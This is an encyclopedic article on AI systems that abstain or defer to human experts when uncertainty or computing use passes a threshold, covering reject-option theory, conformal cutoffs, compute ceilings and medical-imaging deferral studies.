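# AI systems that limit themselves and hand over to human experts when uncertainty or computing use passes a threshold

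## How a system decides to stop and hand over

An automated system limits itself when it automatically does less because a quantity it measures has passed a set limit. A program that reads chest X-rays may pass a doubtful image to a radiologist without giving a verdict. An autopilot may disconnect when its sensor readings conflict, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft. Systems may also stop for reasons other than uncertainty. Trading software may stop sending orders after sending too many, and a program working through a task on its own may halt when it has used up its computing allowance. All these cases involve a *handover*, the transfer of a case or of control from the system to a person.

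In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out the best decision rule for a pattern-recognition machine that can reject an input instead of classifying it. His paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a general relation between such a machine's error and rejection rates. Later researchers studied the problem as "classification with a reject option" and "selective classification", and as "learning to defer" once they included the person who receives the rejected cases. Nearly all of this work concerns uncertainty. Researchers have mostly studied limits on computing, money or number of actions separately, and findings about one kind of limit do not automatically hold for the other.

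### Trigger, threshold and response

A designer makes three separate choices. The *trigger* is the measured quantity, such as the estimated probability of error or the number of tokens used (tokens are words or parts of words, used to measure a language model's output and much of its computing use). The *threshold* is the trigger value at which the system changes its behaviour. The *response* is what the system does from then on. Two hospitals could use the same program with the same threshold, a 10% estimated chance of error, and still have quite different systems because one hides the doubtful result and the other shows it with a warning.

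In *abstention*, the system withholds an answer that it rates as too uncertain, and a person assesses the case without it. In *advisory-only mode*, the system may still make suggestions, but a person decides and acts. The most drastic response is to stop the activity. This does little harm for a batch of unsent orders, but for a car at speed it may be more dangerous than carrying on. The choice between withholding and advising also depends on how people treat machine advice, since a doctor who has seen a wrong suggestion may err more often than one who has seen none.

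A Microsoft design guideline also allows the system to switch to an older technology or a simpler version of itself at the threshold, instead of handing over to a person. Under the guideline, a system that does hand over should give the person enough notice to consent or react. Most of the common failures it lists have nothing to do with measurement, so a handover can fail even with a good trigger and a well-chosen threshold. The signal may come too late or go unnoticed, or the person may not know how to take over or what to do afterwards.

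### Where an estimate of uncertainty comes from

Counting tokens or orders is easy. Uncertainty is harder, since no instrument reads it off directly, and developers rely on several substitutes.

The most common measure of uncertainty is the model's own probability. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually gives each category a probability, and its developer can use the highest one as the confidence or compute how evenly the probabilities are spread. A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, so the developer must first combine many numbers into one. The obvious method is to add up the "surprise" of the tokens, meaning the negative logarithm of each probability. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, point out that this sum grows with length, so a long correct derivation can look more doubtful than a short wrong guess. Scoring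 only the final answer can have the opposite effect and hide doubt, because the model may give that answer a high probability even after a shaky derivation. They instead take the most surprising tenth of the tokens across the explanation and the answer, and average their surprise.

A system can also estimate its uncertainty from disagreement between answers. A developer can train several models and check whether they agree, or put the same question to one model several times. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, use the second method. Their program groups equivalent answers and sets the confidence level by the size of the largest group. They caution that high agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. A model that has learned something false will repeat it every time. Each additional sample also uses more computing, so a system with a tight computing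 limit may be unable to measure uncertainty this way.

Finally, a developer can ask a language model to state how sure it is as a percentage. This takes very little computing and doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and the developer can only find out whether it tracks accuracy by comparing it with graded answers.

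That comparison tests *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. *Overconfidence* is confidence higher than accuracy, and it does harm when someone acts on a wrong answer. It also makes a system keep cases it should hand over. For example, if the threshold is a 10% chance of error, a system that estimates 5% when the true figure is 15% will keep the case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category as a partial fix.

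A poorly calibrated confidence score can still be used to decide when a system should hand over. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the score only needs to rank cases correctly from least to most risky. If a system is right 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and 70% of the time when it reports 90%, a developer with graded cases can still find the right threshold. If the score ranks wrong answers among the safest, changing the threshold won't fix the problem.

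### Chow's rule and the expert who also errs

Suppose that a wrong answer costs C and a refusal costs r, and that the model's probability of error on the case at hand is p. Answering then costs p × C on average. Refusing costs r, whatever the truth turns out to be. Refusal is therefore cheaper when

p × C > r, or equivalently p > r / C.

Under Chow's rule, if the penalty is 1,000 for an error and 50 for a refusal, the system should refuse whenever its probability of error exceeds 50/1,000, or 5%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories, where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, so the estimate has to be accurate only near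 the thresholds. With two categories, refusing is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half that of an error, because even a random guess is right half the time on average.

The rule treats refusal as the end of the matter. In practice somebody then has to decide the case, and that person makes mistakes too. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the fixed price of refusal with the cost of the expert's actual decision. If consulting the expert is free and all errors cost the same, the system should refer a case only when its own expected error is at least as high as the expert's. A consultation fee fits into the same analysis. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) writes the whole cost of deferring as a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed fee. Take C as the weight, r as the fee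 and q as the expert's probability of error, and the rule becomes: refer when

p × C > r + q × C, or equivalently p > q + r / C.

With an error cost of 1,000, a referral cost of 50 and an expert who errs on 4% of cases, the threshold is 4% + 5% = 9%. If the model has a 7% chance of error on a case, the expected loss is 70 if it answers and 50 + 40 = 90 if it refers, so it should answer. Chow's original rule, with its threshold of 5%, would refer this case and increase the expected loss by 20. At a 12% chance of error, the expected loss from answering rises to 120 while referral stays at 90, so the system should refer. The same logic applies to predictions of a quantity, such as a price or a dose. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

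The rule requires the expert's chance of error on this particular case, and the 4% figure, an average over all cases, may be a poor guide to it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for chains of two models, where the first passes hard inputs to a second that uses more computing, but its mathematics applies equally when the second decider is human. The best rule compares the two deciders case by case and defers only if the expected reduction in error exceeds the penalty set for deferring. A threshold on the first model's confidence alone does just as well if the second decider is equally likely to err on every case. More generally, it does as well whenever the second decider would reduce expected error most on the cases where the first model is least confident.

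They identify three circumstances in which that condition fails. First, the second decider may be a specialist that is excellent on some cases but worse than the first model on others, so referring every low-confidence case sends some to the worse decider. Second, the correct label may be partly random, as with mislabelled data, in which case the first model's low confidence is justified but the second decider can do no better. Third, the cases the system handles in use may differ from those on which the developer set the threshold. This difference, called *distribution shift*, can make a once reasonable confidence estimate misleading. Mozannar and Sontag point out that an expert may, however, hold information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history when the model has only the image. This is the best reason to refer a case to a person, but it is hard to exploit, because the model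 must judge from the information it has whether the missing information would help.

The cost of a referral also changes, because experts have limited time and every case that joins the queue delays the others. Saketos and colleagues build this into the threshold by counting both the reviewer's fee and the future delay that one more referral causes. Their model assumes that experts are always right, so the system compares the expected cost of its own error with the full cost of review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error costs 1,000 and a referral costs 50 when the queue is empty. The system then refers every answer with less than a 95% chance of being right. If a backlog raises the cost of a referral to 150, it refers only answers below 85%. An answer with a 90% chance of being right would therefore go to a reviewer when the queue is empty but not during the backlog. This policy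 is correct given those costs, though a customer or patient might well object to it.

Learning the threshold while the system is in use can also go wrong in their setting, because nobody checks the answers that the system keeps. It gets feedback only on the cases that it refers. If early results make some confidence level look more reliable than it is, the system stops referring cases at that level and no longer receives the evidence that would correct the mistake. To counter this, Saketos and colleagues use a lower bound on accuracy instead of the best estimate, which sends more cases to the experts until there are enough graded answers.

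### Coverage and selective error

*Coverage* is the share of all cases that the system answers itself, and *selective error* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system can usually lower its selective error by answering fewer cases. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) made this trade-off the central object of study.

An invented example shows the trade-off between coverage and selective error, and how selective error can make a system look better than it is. A program handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. Its developer then has it withhold the 200 most uncertain cases, which include 60 of the errors. The program now answers 800 cases with 40 errors, so coverage falls to 80% and selective error halves to 5%. The *wrong-submission rate*, which is wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those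 withheld, is 4%. But experts must still decide the 200 withheld cases. If they get 50 of them wrong, total errors fall only from 100 to 90.

The gain disappears once the earlier costs are applied. Before the change, 100 errors at 1,000 each cost 100,000. Afterwards, 90 errors cost 90,000 and 200 referrals at 50 each cost 10,000, for the same total. The extended rule also shows no gain. The program erred on 30% of the withheld cases, and the experts' error rate of 25% plus 5% for the referral (50 out of 1,000) is also 30%. Had the experts erred on only 4% of those cases, there would have been 48 errors in all and a total cost of 58,000. The program's selective error is 5% whether the experts err on 25% or 4% of the withheld cases. A study that reports only selective error therefore can't show whether self-limitation reduces harm, because that also depends on what happens to the withheld cases.

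El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the extreme of the trade-off between errors and refusals, a system that must never be wrong when it answers. They assumed that the data contain no noise and that some perfect rule exists. Their strategy considers every candidate rule that fits the training examples and answers only when all of them agree. Because the true rule is among the candidates, a unanimous answer is certain to be right. If the number of candidates is finite, refusals become rare as examples accumulate. With infinitely many candidates, they may not. Even for simple rules that divide the cases with a straight boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a situation in which a system that guarantees zero error has to refuse every case. Such a system can answer more often in less contrived situations, but in general, demanding very few errors can mean getting very few answers.

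A developer can also use coverage or selective error to set the threshold. Chow's rule requires the developer to state how bad a refusal is compared with an error, which is difficult when, say, errors are measured in injuries and referrals in hours of work. Franc and colleagues compare it with two alternatives. The developer can set the highest tolerable selective error and have the system answer as many cases as that allows, or set the coverage and make the selective error as low as possible. They prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of policy, differing only in the threshold. The system answers when the expected loss on a case is below the threshold and refuses when it is above. Setting the coverage suits an organisation limited by how fast its staff can process refused cases, the situation that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes. If reviewers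 can take 200 cases in 1,000, the system sends them the 200 most uncertain. The weakness is that this limit stays the same on a bad day, when perhaps 400 cases deserve a second look.

### Setting a cutoff from labelled cases

All of this presupposes probabilities that nobody knows exactly. What a developer usually has is an uncertainty score of doubtful calibration and a few hundred cases with known answers. *Conformal risk control*, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, turns these into a cutoff with a guarantee. Chen and Li work out the version for a system that either gives an answer or withholds it:

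1. Fix the system and its uncertainty score. Run the system on n labelled cases that played no part in building it, and record each score and whether the answer was right.
2. Choose a target a for the wrong-submission rate. Compute (n + 1) × a and keep the whole part, j.
3. Put the wrong answers in order of uncertainty, lowest first. The score of the j-th is the cutoff.
4. From then on, give an answer only if its score lies strictly below the cutoff, and withhold it otherwise.

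If n = 400 and a = 6.5%, then 401 × 0.065 = 26.065, so j = 26 and the cutoff is the 26th lowest score among the wrong answers. At most 25 of the wrong answers in the labelled set would have passed. If the set contains fewer than 26 wrong answers, errors are already rare enough and the system may give every answer. If j is zero, as it is at this target with fewer than 15 labelled cases, the system must withhold every answer.

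The probability that the system submits a wrong answer on a new case is guaranteed to be at most j / (n + 1), here 26/401 or about 6.48%. Among the new case and the 400 labelled ones, at most 26 would be submitted with a wrong answer if the other 400 had set the cutoff. If the new case is no different in kind from the rest, it is equally likely to be any of the 401, so the probability that it is one of those 26 or fewer is at most 26/401. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model or a calibrated score, but a bad score makes the system withhold many good answers.

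The procedure assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrive carries no information. Distribution shift breaks it. Chen and Li bound the effect by the largest gap, over all possible cutoffs, between the original and new populations in the share of wrong answers that score below the cutoff. Measuring that gap requires labels from the new population, and in Chen and Li's tests, cutoffs from one set of mathematics problems worked poorly on another. The remedy is to collect new labelled cases and repeat the procedure.

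The guarantee also applies to the average over many possible labelled sets and new cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the general method to outlining growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of the relevant pixels. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, which is wide enough to put many single divisions above the target. A hospital that sets its cutoff once could therefore miss more than its target.

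The most important limitation for judging a deployed system is that the method bounds the wrong-submission rate but not selective error, the share of submitted answers that are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak system answers 130 cases in 1,000 and gets 65 of them wrong. Its wrong-submission rate is 6.5%, exactly on target, but half the answers the user sees are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues require a loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter, and prove that without this condition the method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount. The number of wrong submissions meets the condition because a stricter cutoff never adds any, but selective error can rise if the cutoff removes proportionally more right answers than wrong ones.

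Other procedures do certify selective error, but they need more labelled data. Chen and Li use one that tests a fixed list of candidate cutoffs and accepts a 10% risk that the certificate is false. With ten candidates and a target of 10% selective error, it requires at least 44 accepted answers in the labelled set, even if all of them are correct. If the system rarely answers, getting that many can take a large labelled set.

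### Ceilings on computing and other resources

A *compute ceiling* is a limit on the computing that a system may use for a task or a period. Money, messages or orders can be limited in the same way. In practice, a ceiling is easier to use than an uncertainty threshold. Tokens can be counted exactly, so calibration is not an issue, and the count is available while the work is still under way. The ceiling can be set from a log of past use, without anyone grading answers.

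The simplest ceiling is a fixed cap, such as 4,000 tokens for each problem. It is easy to explain and enforce, and it suits a fixed budget, but it is the same for easy and hard tasks. The alternative is to base the ceiling on normal use. An operator records how much a large number of ordinary, successfully completed tasks consumed and sets the ceiling at a high percentile, say the 99th, which only one task in a hundred exceeded. Each type of task should have its own ceiling, since one that fits short questions would interrupt every long one. The operator must also keep faulty runs out of the baseline and be careful about updating it automatically. If a fault raises consumption a little each week and the baseline follows, the ceiling rises too, and the fault can go undetected.

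Setting the computing ceiling at a percentile of normal use fixes the rate of false alarms in advance. If a system handles 5,000 tasks a day and 5 of them get stuck in a loop, a ceiling at the 99th percentile will stop all 5, provided they run long enough, along with about 50 healthy tasks. The person receiving these handovers will find a real fault in roughly one of every eleven. Raising the ceiling to the 99.9th percentile improves that to about one in two, but each looping task then uses more computing before it stops.

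Heavy computing use is at best indirect evidence of error. A system may run for a long time because it is working correctly through a hard task, and a confident mistake can take very little computing. Chen and Li ran Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 500 competition mathematics problems under two fixed token caps. Doubling the cap from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens raised the share of problems answered correctly from 7.6% to 35.4%, and the share answered incorrectly only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Nearly all of the additional answers were right, so running past 4,000 tokens was not a sign of error on those problems. The result comes from one model and one kind of task. More than 60% of the problems still had no answer at the higher cap, and the test does not show what longer runs would have produced.

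An operator can test whether high token use predicts errors in a particular system by grading a sample of high-use runs and comparing their error rate with that of ordinary runs. If the rate is well above that of ordinary runs, token use can serve as the uncertainty score in the conformal procedure. If the two rates are similar, the ceiling is justified only by what it saves. It reliably limits the size of a loss. For example, a purchasing program limited to 20 orders of at most 50 dollars each cannot spend more than 1,000 dollars before a person reviews its work, regardless of how wrong or confident it is.

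## Medical systems that return doubtful cases to doctors

A program that reads mammograms does roughly the same amount of computing on every image, so its computing use doesn't show which images are difficult. Researchers in medical imaging have therefore studied uncertainty thresholds rather than limits on computing use. Some studies count only the program's mistakes on the cases it keeps, while others also count the doctors' mistakes on the cases it hands over.

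### Breast screening with two thresholds

In Germany's national breast-screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a consensus conference resolves their disagreements. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this setting called decision referral. A program gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks. It labels the examination normal if the score is below a lower threshold, and treats it as a confident suspicion if the score is above an upper threshold. It leaves the examinations in between to the radiologist, who reads them without advice from the program.

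In the clinic, if the system labelled images normal, the radiologist would get a prefilled report and could still overrule it. If the system was confident that the images were suspicious, it would hide its prediction at first so as not to bias the radiologist's reading. A warning, which Leibig and colleagues call the safety net, would appear only if the radiologist rated the images below 3 on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 4 means suspicious and 5 highly suspicious.

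The safety net is there because a program that sorts out normal examinations misses some cancers. Earlier programs that did only this sorting could spare radiologists a large share of examinations, but they missed too many cancers. A program that also has an upper threshold can make up for the cancers it misses by catching others that the radiologist overlooked.

Leibig and colleagues set the thresholds using 15% of the data from six screening sites, which they kept apart from the training and test data. They defined the thresholds by *sensitivity*, the share of cancers found, and *specificity*, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. A lower threshold at 97% sensitivity means the program would label 3% of cancers normal, and an upper threshold at 98% specificity means 2% of healthy women would trigger false warnings. For each pair of thresholds, the researchers calculated the combined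 performance of the program and the radiologist, using the program's label where it was confident and the radiologist's original decision everywhere else.

The researchers wanted the highest sensitivity that did not reduce specificity, and the pair at 97% and 98% gave the best trade-off. They did not have to assign a numerical weight to a missed cancer, which Chow's rule would require, but refusing to give up any specificity is still a judgement about how much false alarms matter.

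The most important test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data. The table gives results for three of the threshold pairs, weighted to reflect the usual proportion of cancers in screening.

| Who decides | Normal examinations that the program clears | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no AI | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
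| Program alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

Working alone, the program found fewer cancers than the average radiologist and raised more false alarms. With the thresholds at 97% and 98%, the program and the radiologist together did better than either alone, because the program is much more reliable on the cases it keeps. Given one random examination with cancer and one random normal examination, it scores the one with cancer higher 95.1% of the time. This rises to 98.2% among the examinations on which it is confident, and it outperformed the radiologists on those.

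If 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer, one unaided radiologist would find about 52 of the cancers and wrongly flag about 656 healthy women. Decision referral would find about 54 cancers and wrongly flag about 567 healthy women, with the software correctly clearing about 6,260 examinations. A screening programme could also choose other thresholds from the table. Moving them to 99% and 95% would find two more cancers, but would also flag about 330 more healthy women and leave the radiologist with more to read.

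Decision referral also held up better at the new sites than the program did alone. Leibig and colleagues had set a single threshold for the program working alone, to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 86%. At the new sites, its sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points lower than that of the radiologists there, although it ranked cases as well as before. Decision referral raised sensitivity by 3.6 points on the data used to set the thresholds, 4.0 points among other women from the same six sites, and 2.6 points at the new sites. A plausible reason is that a single threshold falls among the doubtful cases, where a small change in scores reverses many answers, while decision referral sends those cases to a radiologist.

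These results count the errors of both the program and the radiologist, but the two never worked together. Leibig and colleagues simulated their collaboration by combining the program's labels with decisions that radiologists had already made in routine practice. They assumed that a radiologist would accept every prefilled report and every warning. A radiologist who corrected some of the program's mistakes would do better than the simulation, and one who dismissed correct warnings would do worse. The radiologists had also been reading every examination, and they might read differently if a program removed most of the easy ones. The company Vara, which employed several of the researchers, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

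The data also left out cancers that screening missed, so at least one of two radiologists had found every cancer included. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), an evaluation of Google's mammography program in the British National Health Service, shows how much this can affect measured sensitivity. It followed women for 39 months and so also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. The first radiologist's sensitivity was only 43.7%, about half the German figure, and the program's was 54.1%. The program picked up a quarter of the interval cancers. Decision referral might also catch some of them, or it might label them normal with high confidence, but data limited to cancers found at screening cannot show which.

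### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of decision referral in everyday use. PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could choose whether to use viewing software that included the AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used that software.

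The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the other group, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without it, so they found the additional cancers without recalling more women. Of the women recalled, 17.9% had cancer in the AI group and 14.9% in the other. Unlike the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, PRAIM measured the combined performance of doctors and AI on real patients.

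The study's weakness is that the radiologists decided when to use the AI. If they tended to use it for particular kinds of examination, the two groups of women would have differed from the start. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists had read an examination and for what the AI had predicted. This can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as something in the image that the radiologist noticed but that didn't affect the AI's prediction. Random allocation would have balanced such differences on average. Without it, the 17.6% is an association, and the AI's real effect could be smaller or larger.

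Even a randomised version of PRAIM would not show how much abstention contributed. The control group had no AI, so the comparison tests the combined effect of normal labels, warnings and abstention on doubtful cases. To measure the effect of abstention alone, researchers would have to compare this program with an otherwise identical one that gave its opinion on every examination. A higher detection rate also doesn't show how many cancers each group missed, which takes years of follow-up to find out, or how many of the additional cancers would ever have harmed the women.

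### Learning where doctors do better

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) presents CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to learn at which scores doctors do better than the AI. Decision referral, by contrast, assumes that the cases worth referring lie in the middle of the score range. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the doctor's decision and the true diagnosis. It does not need the image, so a hospital can add it to an AI product without access to the product's inner workings.

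CoDoC compares how the AI and doctors performed on past cases at each level of the AI's score. For example, if the AI was right on 80% of past cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and doctors were right on 88%, CoDoC would refer new cases in that range to doctors. If the AI was right on 95% of cases between 0.8 and 0.9 and doctors on 90%, CoDoC would leave those to the AI. Even a case with a confident score can be referred if doctors have done better on such cases.

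On data from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with an arbitrator while missing no more cancers, and it reduced the doctors' workload by 66%. It also reduced false positives by 5–15%, at the same rate of missed cases, with three of the five commercial programs tested for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, but showed no such benefit with the other two. These figures include the errors of both the AI and the doctors but, like those of Leibig and colleagues, they come from past records.

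CoDoC uses only the AI's score to decide whether to hand a case to a doctor. It therefore makes the same decision for two patients with the same score, even if a doctor would find one case easy and the other nearly impossible. Its comparison between the AI and doctors can also go out of date when the doctors, the patients or the AI change.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to other organs. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system that stages scarring of the liver and decides when to consult a radiologist. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at early scarring. The combined system needed 73.7–92.0% fewer assessments by radiologists. Its accuracy was measured with the Obuchowski index, which shows how well a method ranks patients by disease stage,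 with 1 being a perfect ranking. The AI and radiologists together scored 0.92 on the internal test set and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external ones.

A simpler alternative to referral is to have both the AI and a doctor read every case. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated this for chest X-rays with an AI program and one emergency physician. If a finding by either was enough to call an X-ray abnormal, sensitivity was 90.0%, but specificity fell to 90.0%, from 97.0% for the AI alone. If both had to agree, specificity rose to 99.5%, but sensitivity dropped to 45.0%. Neither rule uses confidence, so each improves one measure but worsens the other. A referral system can improve both, as in the German simulation, if it gives each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

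### Abstention in pathology and X-ray reading

Many of the newest studies measure only the AI's errors and do not follow cases after handover. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026) notes that comparatively little work has been done on abstention in medical imaging. It also warns that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, which is a reason to use labelled cases to set the threshold.

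*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUECAM, a framework that helps an image-recognition model distinguish two common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on microscope slides. TRUECAM divides each slide into small tiles and ignores those that don't help to tell the two types apart. It then uses conformal prediction, a relative of conformal risk control, to produce a set of possible answers. If the set contains only one cancer type, the system gives that as its answer, but if it contains both, the system abstains and a pathologist decides.

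The user chooses how often the set must include the right type, for example in 95% of cases. Since there are only two types, the system gives a wrong answer only when its set leaves out the right one. A 95% target therefore limits wrong answers to 5% of cases.

In one test, an older model called Inception-v3 misclassified 14 patients on its own. With TRUECAM and a 95% target, it misclassified fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15. The model alone was right for 84.3% of patients, so the test group must have numbered about 90, and the model with TRUECAM classified roughly 83% of them.

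Abstention accounts for only part of this improvement. TRUECAM also changes the model, and those changes raised accuracy to about 90% before any abstention, which would leave about nine errors. The better model therefore removed roughly five errors, and abstention removed another five. By the same estimate, the system would have been right about ten of the 15 patients it passed to a pathologist.

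A stricter target reduces coverage much further. With a 99% target, a version of the system without tile selection cut selective error from about one in eight to 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues report that it gave a correct answer for 7 more patients than a competing method, an increase of 23.4%. That implies correct answers for about 37 patients, or some 40% of the group. Pathologists would have to decide nearly all the rest, and the study measured only the AI's errors, not how well pathologists would do on those cases.

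Abstention can also affect some patients more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared the average size of the answer sets for patients of different races and sexes, since larger sets mean more abstention. With a 90% target, TRUECAM reduced the gap in set size between racial groups by 42.2% in one collection of slides and 27.4% in another, compared with the same conformal method on the unmodified model.

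These systems depend on an uncertainty measure that separates right answers from wrong ones. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* (2026) describes a program whose measure did not. In the test, the program never classified a cancerous tile as benign, and its errors were all between the same two cancer types that TRUECAM distinguishes. It estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. The results varied almost equally for right and wrong answers, so sending the most uncertain tiles to a pathologist would have caught few more errors than choosing tiles at random, whatever the threshold.

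Zhang and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout and found that it did little better than the unmodified model. Their own measure, which reflects how far a new image lies from the training images, led to more correct answers and fewer abstentions. It was also five times as fast because it does not need repeated runs.

A program can be accurate when it answers and still miss many cases that it should refer. *AdURA-Net* (2026), a system for chest X-rays, was right in 95.28% of its confident predictions, but it recognised only 46.75% of the cases labelled uncertain in its dataset. If those labels are a good guide to which X-rays need a doctor's judgement, the system failed to refer more than half of the cases that needed it. This test, too, covered the AI alone.

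Accuracy can also rise without helping patients with disease much. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a program on images from inside the digestive tract after a change in image resolution. When the program answered only the quarter of cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from specificity, which rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. Sensitivity reached only 61.1%, so the program still missed almost four in ten abnormalities in the cases it kept. Like the lower threshold in decision referral, it recognised normal images well, but it had no safety net. Without the change in resolution, it classified every case in its most confident quarter correctly.

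Other results are harder to translate into errors avoided. *Self-supervised 3D deep learning on preoperative contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) describes a program that predicts from CT scans whether oesophageal cancer has spread to many lymph nodes. Its chance of ranking a patient with such spread above one without it rose from 86.0% to about 90.5% when the researchers set aside the 30% of patients whose predictions were most uncertain. Those patients would need more tests, and the benefit depends on how good the tests are.

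Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a mammography system that shows the radiologist how reliable its interpretation is. It had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of the women it classified as cancer-free were cancer-free. In a typical screening population, where 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a program that called every mammogram normal would reach 99.4% on the second measure. The test group must have had a far higher rate of cancer, so the 94.6% figure is of little use for predicting how the system would perform in ordinary screening.

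### Moving a threshold to another hospital

Hospitals differ in their scanners, staining methods and patients, so a threshold that works in one can fail in another. Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme form of this problem by mixing lung-cancer slides with an equal number of slides outside the model's scope, such as lung tissue without cancer. The model can name only two cancers, so it must be wrong about tissue without cancer. Its sets of possible answers were supposed to include the correct one in 95% of cases, but did so in only 47.7%.

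TRUECAM therefore checks whether a slide resembles the training data before diagnosing it. This check caught 98% of the out-of-scope slides and raised the figure back to 93.1%, but it rejected 13.1% of the suitable slides, which pathologists would also have to read. Some unsuitable slides still get through, so a further adjustment makes the system abstain more often as their share grows. This kept the result close to 95%.

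The check also helped with real data when Zhang and colleagues trained the model on one public collection of slides and tested it on another. Setting aside the slides that looked least like the training data improved accuracy on the rest and reduced abstention. The researchers could not establish what made the two collections different, so it is hard to predict how the check would perform at a third site.

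Another remedy is to reset the threshold using local cases. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) tested this on types of pancreatic cancer, using gene data instead of images. For patients from a different source, the system's list of possible subtypes included the right one about 10 percentage points less often than the target rate. Resetting the threshold with a modest number of labelled cases from the new group restored the target rate. Without that step, the shortfall was large enough to rule out using the system without a doctor.

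Google's mammography program had the same problem at working hospitals. After the study of past mammograms, the researchers ran it on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect the women's care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers needed to recalibrate the threshold. This program was a candidate to replace one of the two human readers and did not abstain, but a system that abstains also depends on where its thresholds are set. For pathology, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) recommends testing a program in each laboratory and on each scanner, and deciding beforehand what to do with poor or unfamiliar slides.

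Recalibration is hardest where disease is rare. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a sample of 1,000 local mammograms contains about six cancers, far too few to set a lower threshold below which only 3% of cancers should fall. A hospital would need almost 17,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers, and even then only three would fall below the threshold.

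## Language models told to answer only above a confidence threshold

In the medical systems, ordinary software compares a program's score with a threshold and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Language models can follow written instructions, so a developer can also put the threshold in the prompt and have the model make the comparison. The trigger is still uncertainty, not computing use.

### A scoring rule that makes abstention pay

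Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*) that this rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers.

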